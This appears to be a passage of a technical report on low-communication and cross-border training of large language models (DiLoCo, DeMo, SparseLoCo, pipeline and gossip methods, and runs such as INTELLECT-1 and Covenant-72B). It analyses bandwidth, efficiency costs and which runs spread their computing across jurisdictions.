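Nous Research itself ran the largest comparison, training Hermes 4.3, a chat model with 36 billion weights, once centrally and once with DisTrO on 24 machines connected over the internet. According to the company, sending updates added no training time and the DisTrO version scored better. But this was post-training, a shorter stage that starts from a finished base model, and Peng and colleagues had already expected post-training to tolerate far more compression than pre-training. Nous Research has also used DisTrO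 to pre-train its Consilience model, which has 40 billion weights.

### SparseLoCo: rare and small exchanges

DiLoCo and DeMo save data in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues, in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, compress momentum as DeMo does but synchronize infrequently. Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, starts from DiLoCo. Each site adds its error-feedback store to its DiLoCo update, picks the largest numbers in each block of 4,096, and rounds them to 2 bits. The sites average these sparse updates, multiply the average by a learning rate, and subtract the result from the shared weights.

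SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues found that adding top-k sparsification to unmodified DiLoCo gave poor results. When they removed the outer momentum and used error feedback, top-k sparsification produced a better model than sending everything. Sending randomly chosen numbers made the model slightly worse, and quantization alone made no difference.

They suspected that the error-feedback store served the same function as the momentum, since both add up changes that point the same way from round to round. To check this, they gave each replica its own outer momentum instead of a shared one. The loss was 2.759, compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo, as expected, because averaging the separate momenta gives the same result. They then deleted the largest quarter of each replica's momentum after every round, just as an error-feedback store loses its largest entries when they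 are sent. The loss was still 2.761, whereas removing the momentum altogether raised it to 2.868.

Their main comparison used eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. Each figure in the column for the whole run is the size of one update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Share of numbers sent | Exchanges | One update | Whole run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
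| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 3.12% | 2,445 | 40 MB | 98 GB | 2.86 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

When sites sent 3.12% of the numbers, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending almost 900 times less data. At 0.78% it did worse than DiLoCo, so there is a limit to how much a site can leave out. Sarfi and colleagues tested models with up to 2 billion weights. Lidin and colleagues have since used SparseLoCo with H = 30 to train Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. With this setting and 146-fold compression, each site sends about 4,400 times less data than if it sent a 32-bit gradient every step.

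### Why sparse updates suit a few large sites

Full updates are easy to add up as they pass around a ring, because the sum of two updates is no longer than either of them. Sparse updates from different sites usually contain different weights, so their sum has more entries than any one of them. In these methods, each site instead receives every other site's update separately, and the amount it downloads grows with the number of sites. In DeMo with 32 of 4,096 patterns, a worker sends 128 times less data than without compression, but with eight workers it receives only 16 times less. *DeMo* treats this as a limit of all top-k methods and recommends the optimizer for a small number of data centres, each acting as one large worker.

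For the trillion-weight model, the smallest possible H then depends on the number of sites. The table assumes that each site has 25 Gbps in each direction and that the chips keep training during the exchange. With K sites, each site receives 2(K − 1)/K times the size of a full update if they send full updates around a ring, and K − 1 times the size of a sparse update if they send sparse ones.

| What a site sends | Time to send one update | Smallest H, 2 sites | Smallest H, 8 sites |
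|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 32 bits | 1,280 seconds | 128 | 224 |
| All weights, 4 bits | 160 seconds | 16 | 28 |
| 64 of every 4,096 weights, 14 bits each | 8.75 seconds | 1 | 7 |

By the same formulas, sparse updates would take longer than full 4-bit updates if there were 37 or more sites. A company with one large site in each of several countries is far below that number, but an open network with hundreds of participants exceeds it.

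### Splitting the model

In all the methods so far, each site has to hold and train a complete copy of the model. *FlexDeMo* (2025) adapts DeMo to models that don't fit on one chip, but each site still needs a complete copy, spread over several chips. Someone with one home GPU therefore can't help train a large model this way. Pipeline parallelism avoids the problem by giving each participant only some of the layers.

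The participants then exchange activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. For each token, a participant receives a list from the previous layers, runs it through its own layers and sends the result on. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the same route. The amount of data exchanged depends on the number of tokens and the model's width (the length of the list), not directly on the number of weights.

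Slow links delay training less when the model is wider. A layer of width d multiplies a list of d numbers by matrices with about d × d entries, which takes on the order of d² operations, but it passes on only d numbers. Doubling the width therefore quadruples each layer's computation but only doubles the data it sends. Epoch AI traces this argument, known as the square-cube law, to a 2023 paper by Ryabinin and colleagues on SWARM, a method for running such pipelines on unreliable machines. Giving each participant more layers also helps, because it adds computation without adding traffic. The advantage shrinks if the developer uses faster chips for the larger model, because the computation finishes sooner but the data takes just as long to send.

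The traffic can still be very large. Suppose the trillion-weight model has a width of 16,384, trains on batches of 63 million tokens (as DeepSeek-V3 did) and sends 16 bits per number. Splitting the model between two sites would mean sending about 16.5 trillion bits in each direction at every step, which would take 11 minutes on the 25 Gbps line. DiLoCo at 32 bits per number would take 21 minutes, but only once every H steps.

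Pluralis Research, a company that trains models on volunteers' machines, has therefore looked for a way to compress activations. Its Protocol Models restrict the activations to a small subspace. For example, if all the lists of 4,096 numbers are combinations of the same 40 patterns, a participant can send the strength of each pattern and the receiver can rebuild the whole list. According to Epoch AI, this makes the activations up to 100 times smaller. In the trillion-weight example, a 100-fold reduction would cut the 11 minutes to 6.6 seconds, less than the time one step takes, but nobody has tested the method on a model anywhere near that size.

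The most detailed results come from Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. They trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. They split the model into seven stages, with many machines holding a copy of each. Programs called trainers sent each small batch through one machine per stage and back, favouring fast machines and skipping any that had failed. Machines holding the same stage trained on their own gradients and occasionally averaged a small part of their weights in the background, so none had to wait.

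The run took 40 days and used 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model processed about 170,000 tokens per second, and its loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. For the same theoretical computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a central cluster of H100 GPUs. Avraham and colleagues give a rate of 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of pooled capacity, which implies a pool about as powerful as 40 H100s. The method worked on unreliable home machines, but at a very small scale by large developers' standards.

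In separate tests with a model of 1 billion weights, training still worked when some machines were up to 10 times faster than others. Training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered once the failing machines were removed from the run.

Avraham and colleagues stress that no participant ever has the full set of weights, which also changes how a run responds when one country's machines shut down. But Pluralis hosts the services that save copies of the model during training, so the company can presumably assemble all the weights.

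Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, go further and give each block of layers its own training goal, so that blocks don't need to exchange activations or gradients during training. Their best model reached a loss of 1.36, compared with 1.32 for a normally trained one. But it was a small model that predicted text one byte at a time, and they trained it on a single GPU.

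### Exchanging with only a few other sites

Sites can also limit what they receive by exchanging data with only a few others at a time. Researchers call this gossip, because information spreads from site to site over several rounds. Each site keeps a full copy of the model, but the copies are never all identical.

This makes compression harder. Suppose one weight is 1.00 at site A and 1.20 at site B, and training at A lowers it to 0.90. If A sends its update, a decrease of 0.10, B ends up at 1.10 and the two sites are still 0.20 apart. If A sends the new value, 0.90, B can average it with its own, which brings the copies closer together.

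*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) therefore sends the values of weights instead of changes to them. Each site uses error feedback to choose which weights to send, and corrects their values for changes it left out earlier. The receiver doesn't need a record of earlier messages, so every site can switch partners each round.

With 16 sites, each site in a ring exchange sends 1.875 times as many numbers as the model has weights. Sending complete copies to two partners takes 2 times as many. SPICE can send 6.25% of the weights to two partners or 3.125% to four, and either way the total is 0.125 times the number of weights. In Cagnasso and colleagues' tests with 32 replicas of a model with 134 million weights, SPICE reached a lower loss than the other gossip methods they tried and sent less data. It also kept most of its speed when some connections slowed down temporarily.

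## Training runs that have crossed borders

Developers describe many training runs as "decentralized", "globally distributed" or "over the internet". These terms refer to how the machines connect and don't establish which country's law applies to them. Two machines in the same city can train a model over the internet, but a run crosses borders only if it has sites in two or more countries.

Prime Intellect, a company that pools GPUs from many providers, carried out two runs in 2024 that clearly meet this definition, OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1. Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B came later and were larger, but the evidence that their chips were in several countries is weaker.

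The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common estimate is

total FLOP = 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to run the model forwards, and about four more to work backwards and compute the gradient.

### OpenDiLoCo: Canada, Finland and the United States

In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on four machines, each with eight H100 GPUs and its own copy of the model. The machines were in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, and each belonged to a different cloud company. The connections between them ranged from 127 to 935 Mbps, all slower than a good business internet line.

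The replicas used DiLoCo with H = 500 and sent their updates at 16 bits per weight. They trained alone for about 67.5 minutes, or 8.1 seconds per step, and then took 300 seconds on average to exchange updates. The exchange therefore took up

300 ÷ (4,050 + 300) = 6.9%

of the time. The machines also differed in their processors and memory, so the fastest one finished its 500 steps early and had to wait for the others. Allowing for both, the researchers report that the GPUs were busy 90 to 95% of the time.

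The slowest connection accounts for most of the five minutes. One update is 17.6 billion bits. If four replicas pass it around in pieces, each connection carries 1.5 times that amount, which takes about three and a half minutes at 127 Mbps. If the replicas had exchanged updates after every step, as in ordinary training, the GPUs would have spent less than 3% of their time computing.

The evidence on quality comes from a separate experiment that used a model of the same size and also had four replicas. Each run took 44,000 steps.

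| Training method | Computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 11.85 |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas, H = 500 | 4× | 11.14 |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas, H = 125 | 4× | 10.76 |
| Data parallelism, batch 4 times larger | 4× | 10.52 |

The cross-border run used an interval of H = 500, which gave a perplexity 5.9% higher than data parallelism. With H = 125 the difference was 2.3%, but over the same international connections the machines would have stopped for five minutes after every 17 minutes of training, and so computed for about 77% of the time. The run's high utilization therefore depended partly on a longer interval that made the model worse.

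Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that H = 500 was too long here because the batches were large. The replicas processed four times as much text between exchanges as in the team's experiments with a smaller model. The gap to data parallelism was also still narrowing when training ended.

In those smaller experiments, they repeated the main DiLoCo test from 2023 with eight replicas of a model with 150 million weights. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for data parallelism. The DeepMind researchers had found DiLoCo slightly ahead, but their replicas started from a partly trained model, while these started from random weights. DiLoCo was well behind halfway through the 88,000 steps and only caught up at the very end.

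The cross-border run was tiny by commercial standards. At its measured speed, 44,000 steps would take about four and a half days. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 32 of them could perform no more than about 10²² FLOP in that time. The run matters because it used real connections between machines in three countries.

### INTELLECT-1: five countries on three continents

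Later in 2024, Prime Intellect used the same approach to train a model about nine times larger. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 10 billion weights trained on one trillion tokens, which works out at 6 × 10²² FLOP. Thirty providers, both companies and individual supporters, contributed machines in five countries. Up to 14 machines, with 112 H100 GPUs between them, took part at once.

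The machines had 500 Mbps to 4 Gbps of bandwidth. Prime Intellect's software can reduce traffic up to 2,000-fold by synchronizing every 500 steps and sending 8 bits per weight instead of 32. For the run itself, the company reports a 400-fold reduction. This agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 100 steps between synchronizations (H = 100), since replicas exchanged updates 100 times less often than in ordinary training and each update was four times smaller.

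Each replica trained alone for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates with the others for one to seven minutes. The exchange time is about what the connection speeds allow. An 8-bit update for 10 billion weights is 80 billion bits, and with 14 machines in a ring, each connection carries nearly twice that. Sending this much data takes five minutes at 500 Mbps and 37 seconds at 4 Gbps.

The GPUs spent 83% of their time computing when they were spread across continents, and 96% when they were all in the United States. The 13-point difference is a useful measure of the computing time lost by including other continents, but it reflects the speed of the particular connections, and equally slow connections inside one country would have had the same effect.

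These percentages describe how often the GPUs were working, not how fast. While working, they reached 36 to 41% of their theoretical peak speed. Epoch AI assumes 30% when estimating the training speed of a large modern data centre. The long-distance connections evidently did not stop each machine from working efficiently.

Connections sometimes slowed suddenly for no apparent reason. In a ring, one slow connection delays every machine, so a background program kept measuring the bandwidth between machines and looked for the ring whose slowest connection was as fast as possible. Suppose four machines, A, B, C and D, all have good connections to each other except A and B. The order A–B–C–D would use the bad connection, while A–C–B–D would avoid it. With more machines there are far more possible rings, and choosing the best one is a variant of the travelling salesperson problem.

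A machine that joined partway through first had to download the weights and the optimizer state from a machine already in the run, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers tried letting the other machines keep training during the download, but the new machines' loss briefly jumped, so they paused the whole run instead. New machines joined only every few days, so the pauses added little time. All the traffic went through an encrypted private network.

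Epoch AI has estimated that the same connections could have supported a model eight times larger. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each instead of 8, would make each update eight times smaller. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to the model's size, so training the larger model would take 64 times as much computation.

This estimate overstates the compression because it leaves out the positions of the numbers. Recording the positions of a quarter of the numbers in each block of 4,096 takes at least 3.2 bits per position, so the update shrinks by a factor of about 4.4 rather than 8.

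The exchange could also take place while the GPUs kept training, as in Streaming DiLoCo. Suppose the model is n times larger and the developer uses n² times as much computing power. Each token then needs n times as much computation, and Epoch AI expects the batch to grow by n^0.3. The time for a round of training therefore changes by a factor of n × n^0.3 ÷ n² = n^−0.7, while the exchange takes n times as long. The exchange just fits behind the training when

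38 × n^−0.7 = 7 × n

which gives n ≈ 2.7. In practice the schedule would not be perfect, and Epoch AI uses a factor of two. INTELLECT-1 was therefore some way from the limit of what its connections could carry, even without faster lines.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained its next model, which has 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning over a global network that anyone could join. In this kind of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part. The machines that wrote the attempts used four times as much computing as those that adjusted the weights.

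Machines that write attempts need much less coordination than machines doing pre-training, because they can use a version of the model that is a few steps old. Most of the computing can therefore be abroad, while the weights change only on a smaller set of machines. A government with jurisdiction over that smaller set could stop the model from learning, even if most of the GPUs were outside its jurisdiction. Prime Intellect went back to a centralized setup for INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same kind.

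### Consilience 40B and the Psyche network

Consilience 40B is Nous Research's attempt at full pre-training with DisTrO. The model trained on Psyche, the company's network for pooling machines over the internet.

Lidin and colleagues report that its first run used 1.2 trillion tokens. That took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP of compute, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. The text came from two large collections of web pages and one of code. Only approved participants could contribute machines.

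Consilience used DeMo, which exchanges data after every step, so latency would matter more in a cross-border run than it would with DiLoCo. Over a long route, a DiLoCo run with H = 100 is delayed once every 100 steps, while a DeMo run is delayed at every step unless the software overlaps the exchange with the next step.

### Covenant-72B: a run that anyone could join

Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Participants, called peers, needed no approval to join, but each needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which are newer and much more powerful than H100s. The network was therefore made up of small professional sites rather than home computers.

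Each peer trained a full replica of the model with SparseLoCo, which compressed each update to about 2 GB. The model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, but each update was a fifth the size of INTELLECT-1's. At 500 Mbps, an update would take about half a minute to upload, compared with 77 minutes uncompressed.

Each peer uploaded its update to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a US internet company, and the others downloaded it from there instead of connecting to the peer directly. This let Cloudflare's network do most of the distribution and let the project check updates before anyone used them.

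The check was necessary because a peer could send nonsense or copy another peer's work to collect a reward. A program called a validator sampled the updates and measured the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying each one. The validator also had a record of the text assigned to each peer, and it gave a peer a negative score if the update lowered the loss more on random text than on the assigned text.

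The validator combined these scores with faster tests, such as checking whether the peer's copy of the model was up to date, to choose the updates for that round. All peers then downloaded the chosen updates, scaled them to a typical size so that one unusually large update could not dominate, and averaged them. The reward system ran on Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants supply computing for AI projects.

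Each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 393,000 tokens. The main phase of training covered 1.09 trillion tokens in more than 110,000 steps, so on average no more than about 25 peers can have contributed to each round. If each had eight GPUs, that makes about 200 GPUs in all.

With 25 peers, each would have to download 24 updates per round, or about 47 GB. This takes about 13 minutes at 500 Mbps and 1.5 minutes at 4 Gbps. Training Covenant-72B therefore required good connections, even though the updates were very small.

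Open participation also made the run harder to plan. Fewer peers took part than the researchers had expected, so the model needed more steps to process the same amount of text. The researchers had planned to reduce the learning rate steadily, but partway through they held it constant for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. When the loss stopped improving late in the run, they reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

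### How the models compare with ordinary ones

Lidin and colleagues used the same software to test these models and three conventionally trained ones on multiple-choice questions about science, everyday reasoning and academic subjects. The last column of the table averages the seven scores they report, and the FLOP figures come from the formula above.

| Model | Training | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Average score |
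|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 49.0% |
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 57.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | one cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 61.3% |
| LLM360 K2 | one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 69.3% |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 69.6% |
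| LLaMA-2-70B | one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 71.3% |

INTELLECT-1 was trained with about 70% as much computing as Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and scored lower on all seven tests. The gap was widest on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which guessing would give 25%. INTELLECT-1 got 32.7% and LLaMA-2-7B got 41.7%.

Epoch AI sees only a modest loss of quality. It estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its index of model capabilities, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and took a similar amount of computing to train. But Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in programming, so it is hard to compare with a general model. Neither comparison separates the effect of DiLoCo from that of different training text.

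Consilience did much worse, scoring below INTELLECT-1 on every test despite using nearly five times as much computing. Its 24.2% on MMLU is no better than guessing. There was no ordinary training run on the same text for comparison, so it is unclear whether the compression was the cause. Lidin and colleagues tested the model from the project's first run and describe the project as ongoing. They work on a competing method, but anyone can download the models and repeat the tests.

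Covenant-72B is the most encouraging case. It roughly matched K2 with slightly less computing, and came within two points of LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the computing that model used. It beat both models on MMLU, with 67.1%, but did worse than both on four of the seven tests, mostly those of everyday reasoning.

The comparison probably favors Covenant-72B somewhat. Its training ended with 14 billion tokens of carefully chosen text, about a quarter of it instructions and answers, and such material tends to raise scores on tests like MMLU. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to train better models with the same amount of computing. Still, the result is evidence that training over the internet does not necessarily ruin a model of this size.

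### Which runs divided the computing between jurisdictions

The clearest case is OpenDiLoCo, which had half of its GPUs in the United States, a quarter in Canada and a quarter in Finland. Each of its four machines held a complete replica of the model. A US halt order would have covered two of the replicas, and a Canadian or Finnish order would have covered only one.

INTELLECT-1 also trained on machines in more than one jurisdiction, but each jurisdiction's share of the computing changed as machines joined and left. Any period when it trained only on US machines was not cross-border, however far apart those machines were. Google's run across four US regions was not cross-border either.

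The case that Consilience and Covenant-72B crossed borders rests on how their networks worked. Covenant AI calls its run globally distributed, and peers needed no approval, so they could join from any country with suitable chips and a good connection. Several countries therefore probably hosted part of the run, although 25 peers could all have rented GPUs in the same country. Wherever the GPUs were, the run's storage at Cloudflare gave US authorities one obvious place to start enforcing a halt order. Consilience's approved participants may likewise have been in several countries or in one.

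None of these projects was presented as a way around a halt order. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI wanted to use scattered GPUs and let people outside the largest companies help train large models.

| | OpenDiLoCo | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the machines | Four cloud companies | 30 approved providers | Approved participants | Anyone with suitable GPUs |
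| Weights | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Total FLOP | At most about 10²² | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Steps between exchanges | 500 | 100 | 1 | 30 |
| What a site sent | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits per weight | Strongest patterns only | 64 of every 4,096 numbers |
| Countries | Canada, Finland, United States | Five, including the United States | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
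| Computing divided between jurisdictions | Yes | Yes, in changing shares | Possibly | Probably |

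## What spreading a run costs in efficiency

A cross-border run needs more computing, more time or both to produce a model as good as one trained at a single site. Its chips sit idle while they wait for data or for a slower site. Each FLOP also improves the model less because the replicas drift apart, and less still if the sites compress their updates too much. The developer needs extra chips to make up for these losses, and staff at every site.

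Idle chips and less efficient learning both increase the chip time a distributed run needs, and their effects multiply. If the chips compute for 95% of the time and the run needs 1.2 times as many FLOP to reach the same quality, it needs 1.2 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.26 times as much chip time as a run at one site.

### Time lost to waiting

If the chips compute for a share u of the time, the run takes 1/u times as long as it would if they computed constantly. A share of 95% adds about 5% to the run's length, and the 83% that INTELLECT-1 reached across continents adds 20%.

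The last few percentage points of chip utilization need the most bandwidth. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion weights and 26-second steps. With 100 steps between exchanges (H = 100), 2 Gbps keeps the chips busy half the time. Keeping them busy 95% of the time takes 34 Gbps, or 13 Gbps with H = 300. More bandwidth is needed because an exchange can last as long as the training before it at 50% utilization, but only a nineteenth as long at 95%.

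Sites also have to wait for each other. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, trained one model on three supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. Snellius has faster chips than LUMI, and when the work was divided unevenly, it finished 127 seconds early and was idle for 75% of the round. When the researchers gave Snellius more text to process in each step, the sites finished 13 seconds apart and idle time fell to 8% of the round.

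A developer can also choose not to wait for the slowest site. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google researchers tried this with eight groups of chips from two generations. The slowest group ran at least 18% behind the fastest. When all eight waited for each other, they did useful work 84% of the time. When none waited, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4 because most merges included only one group. Delaying each merge by up to one training step, while the chips kept training, let more groups take part, and the score rose to 55.3.

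### Turning a worse model into extra FLOP

If replicas learn less from each FLOP, the model ends up with a higher loss for the same amount of compute. The efficiency penalty is the extra compute needed to bring the loss back down.

For ordinary data parallelism, Charles and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = 18.1 × N^(−0.0953)

where N is the number of weights. They trained each model on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing. Total FLOP is then 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so it grows with the square of the model's size. To reduce the loss by a factor r, N has to grow by a factor of about r^10.5, and total FLOP by r^21.

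Correcting a training loss that is even 1% too high therefore takes 1.01^21 times as much computing, or 23% more.

The conversion is less reliable for larger models. The formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 10 billion weights, but the measured loss was 2.09. Some of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which training can't remove, so the curve flattens as models improve. Between 2.4 and 10 billion weights, the measured losses imply that reducing the loss by 1% takes about 30% more computing. The factors below all use r^21, so they may be somewhat low for large models.

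### The DiLoCo scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's loss changes with its size or with the computing used to train it. To find such laws for DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas and H = 30. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. The replicas divided one batch among them, so eight replicas used no more text or computing than one. The researchers then extrapolated from these results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion weights.

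The table converts their losses into the compute DiLoCo would need to match data parallelism. A value below 1 means DiLoCo did better.

| Weights | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.15 | 1.51 | 2.23 |
| 335 million | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 10 billion | 0.96 | 1.06 | not tested |

The penalty is smaller for larger models. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than data parallelism's at 35 million weights and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two replicas, DiLoCo had a slightly lower loss than data parallelism at 2.4 billion weights and above.

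The penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. With four replicas, the loss was 0.26% higher than with data parallelism at 2.4 billion weights, 0.27% higher at 4 billion and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. The fitted formulas had predicted that four replicas would have the lower loss by 10 billion weights.

The differences at this size are also smaller than the effect of the training settings. At 10 billion weights, DiLoCo with one replica had a loss of 2.086 or 2.103, depending on which formula supplied the settings, compared with 2.090 for data parallelism. The results are good evidence that using two to four replicas reduces efficiency only slightly, but weak evidence that DiLoCo improves large models.

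The researchers also varied H from 1 to 300. Synchronizing at every step (H = 1) gave the worst loss. Above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but less so for larger models. The best outer learning rate depended on H and the number of replicas but hardly on the model's size, so a developer can find it with little compute by testing small models.

DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches, whereas data parallelism got worse quickly when the batch grew past its best size. Large batches let a developer use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps. The table does not show this advantage because it compares each method at its own best batch size. Training on 4 or 16 times as many tokens did not change the overall findings.

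### Epoch AI's factor of 1.5

Epoch AI reads these results as showing that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. Going from one to eight takes three doublings. If each doubling costs the same, it costs the cube root of 1.5, or about 1.14, and K replicas cost

1.5^(log₂K ÷ 3) = K^0.195

times as much computing as one.

Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their DiLoCo runs, in which the loss is proportional to N^(−0.0985) × K^0.0116. Under this formula, the computing needed to reach a given loss grows slightly faster, as K^0.236.

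| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 8.8 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at eight replicas. Epoch AI presents its sixfold figure as a naive estimate. Another formula, with the number of replicas in the exponent of N, better predicted the losses of the models with 2.4 billion weights, but it gives absurd values for thousands of replicas.

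The rule also doesn't account for model size. A factor of 1.5 roughly matches the efficiency loss with eight replicas at 335 million weights, but the loss fell to a factor of 1.25 at 2.4 billion weights.

For small models, each doubling of the number of replicas may reduce efficiency more than the last. *LACCO* (2026) includes a test of DiLoCo on a model with 134 million weights, with H = 30 and a fixed total batch. The loss was 2.941 with two replicas, 2.961 with four, 3.029 with eight and 3.143 with 16. In terms of computing, the three doublings reduced efficiency by factors of about 1.15, 1.6 and 2.2. The test used the same learning rates throughout, whereas Charles and colleagues tuned them for each number of replicas, so poor tuning probably explains part of the increase.

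A better way of averaging the replicas' updates could reduce the penalty. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the Google researchers averaged the lengths and directions of the updates separately, so that the average would not shrink as replicas were added. This made no consistent difference with eight replicas but produced a much better model with 16.

### What hiding and compressing the exchange costs

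Letting training continue during the exchange reduces waiting but can make the model worse. With the method in *LACCO*, the loss was 0.4% higher than ordinary DiLoCo's with two replicas and 0.9% higher with four. Making up the difference would take about 9% and 21% more computing, respectively. If the line is fast enough that the chips would otherwise wait only 5% of the time, this method wastes more computing than it saves. Streaming DiLoCo showed almost no such penalty in DeepMind's tests, which included much larger models.

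Moderate compression seems to barely affect the model's quality. In tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per weight worked about as well as 16, but 2 bits or 1 made the model unacceptably worse. Sarfi and colleagues compressed to 2 bits without this problem, probably because they used error feedback.

Their results also show that the computing needed can rise quickly as sites send less. Judging by its losses, SparseLoCo needed about 8% more computing than ordinary training when the sites sent 3.12% of their numbers, and more than twice as much as ordinary training when they sent 0.78%. The 8% figure is uncertain because the losses are rounded, and both figures include the effect of drift.

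### Less favourable results

DiLoCo caught up so late in Jaghouar and colleagues' eight-replica test that they concluded stopping halfway, after 44,000 steps, would have left a significantly worse model. They also concluded that four replicas would have been better for a run that short. The loss of efficiency therefore depends on how long the run lasts.

Their 1.1-billion-weight model with four replicas also did worse than the scaling laws would suggest. Its gap to data parallelism is equivalent to a factor of roughly 1.2 in computing with H = 125 and 1.7 with H = 500.

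In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained with DiLoCo still does well after the later stages that turn it into a chatbot. They used nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program, which covers every stage from raw text to a working chatbot. The model had about 550 million weights and trained on eight GPUs, each with its own replica. H was 100 in the main stage and 30 afterwards. A third version used DiLoCo for the main stage and ordinary training for the rest.

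| Test after all stages | Ordinary training | DiLoCo | DiLoCo, then ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

Random guessing scores about 25% on both ARC-Easy and MMLU, so both DiLoCo models did no better than chance. On a broad test taken before the later stages, the gap had been much smaller (0.179 compared with 0.207). Acker and colleagues suggest that the replicas' internal representations drift apart and that averaging them causes damage that later training can't repair.

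The experiment doesn't establish this. The DiLoCo model's loss was already 0.15 to 0.20 higher at the end of the main stage, and there was no ordinary model with an equally high loss to compare it with. Such a model might have failed the later tests too. Acker and colleagues consider the gap consistent with the scaling laws, but Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 for a model of this size with eight replicas. Something in the experiment's setup made the gap three to four times larger than it had to be.

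Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo had better results than the nanochat experiment. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens with eight replicas, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for data parallelism. After further training for chat, it scored lower on a harder version of MMLU (18.6 compared with 21.4), much higher on GSM8K (35.4 compared with 23.8) and about the same on two other tests. The researchers think the nanochat model did badly because it was already worse after the main stage, and later training does not close such a gap.

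The run over three supercomputers also gave a poor result. Palanciyan and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion weights for 20,000 steps. It reached a perplexity of 28.2 at one site, 37.5 over two sites and 34.7 over three. By the same conversion, the three-site run would need about 3.5 times as much computing to match the one-site result.

Surprisingly, three sites did better than two, probably because LUMI and Frontier left the three-site run partway through and Snellius finished it alone. Part of that run was therefore effectively ordinary training at one site.

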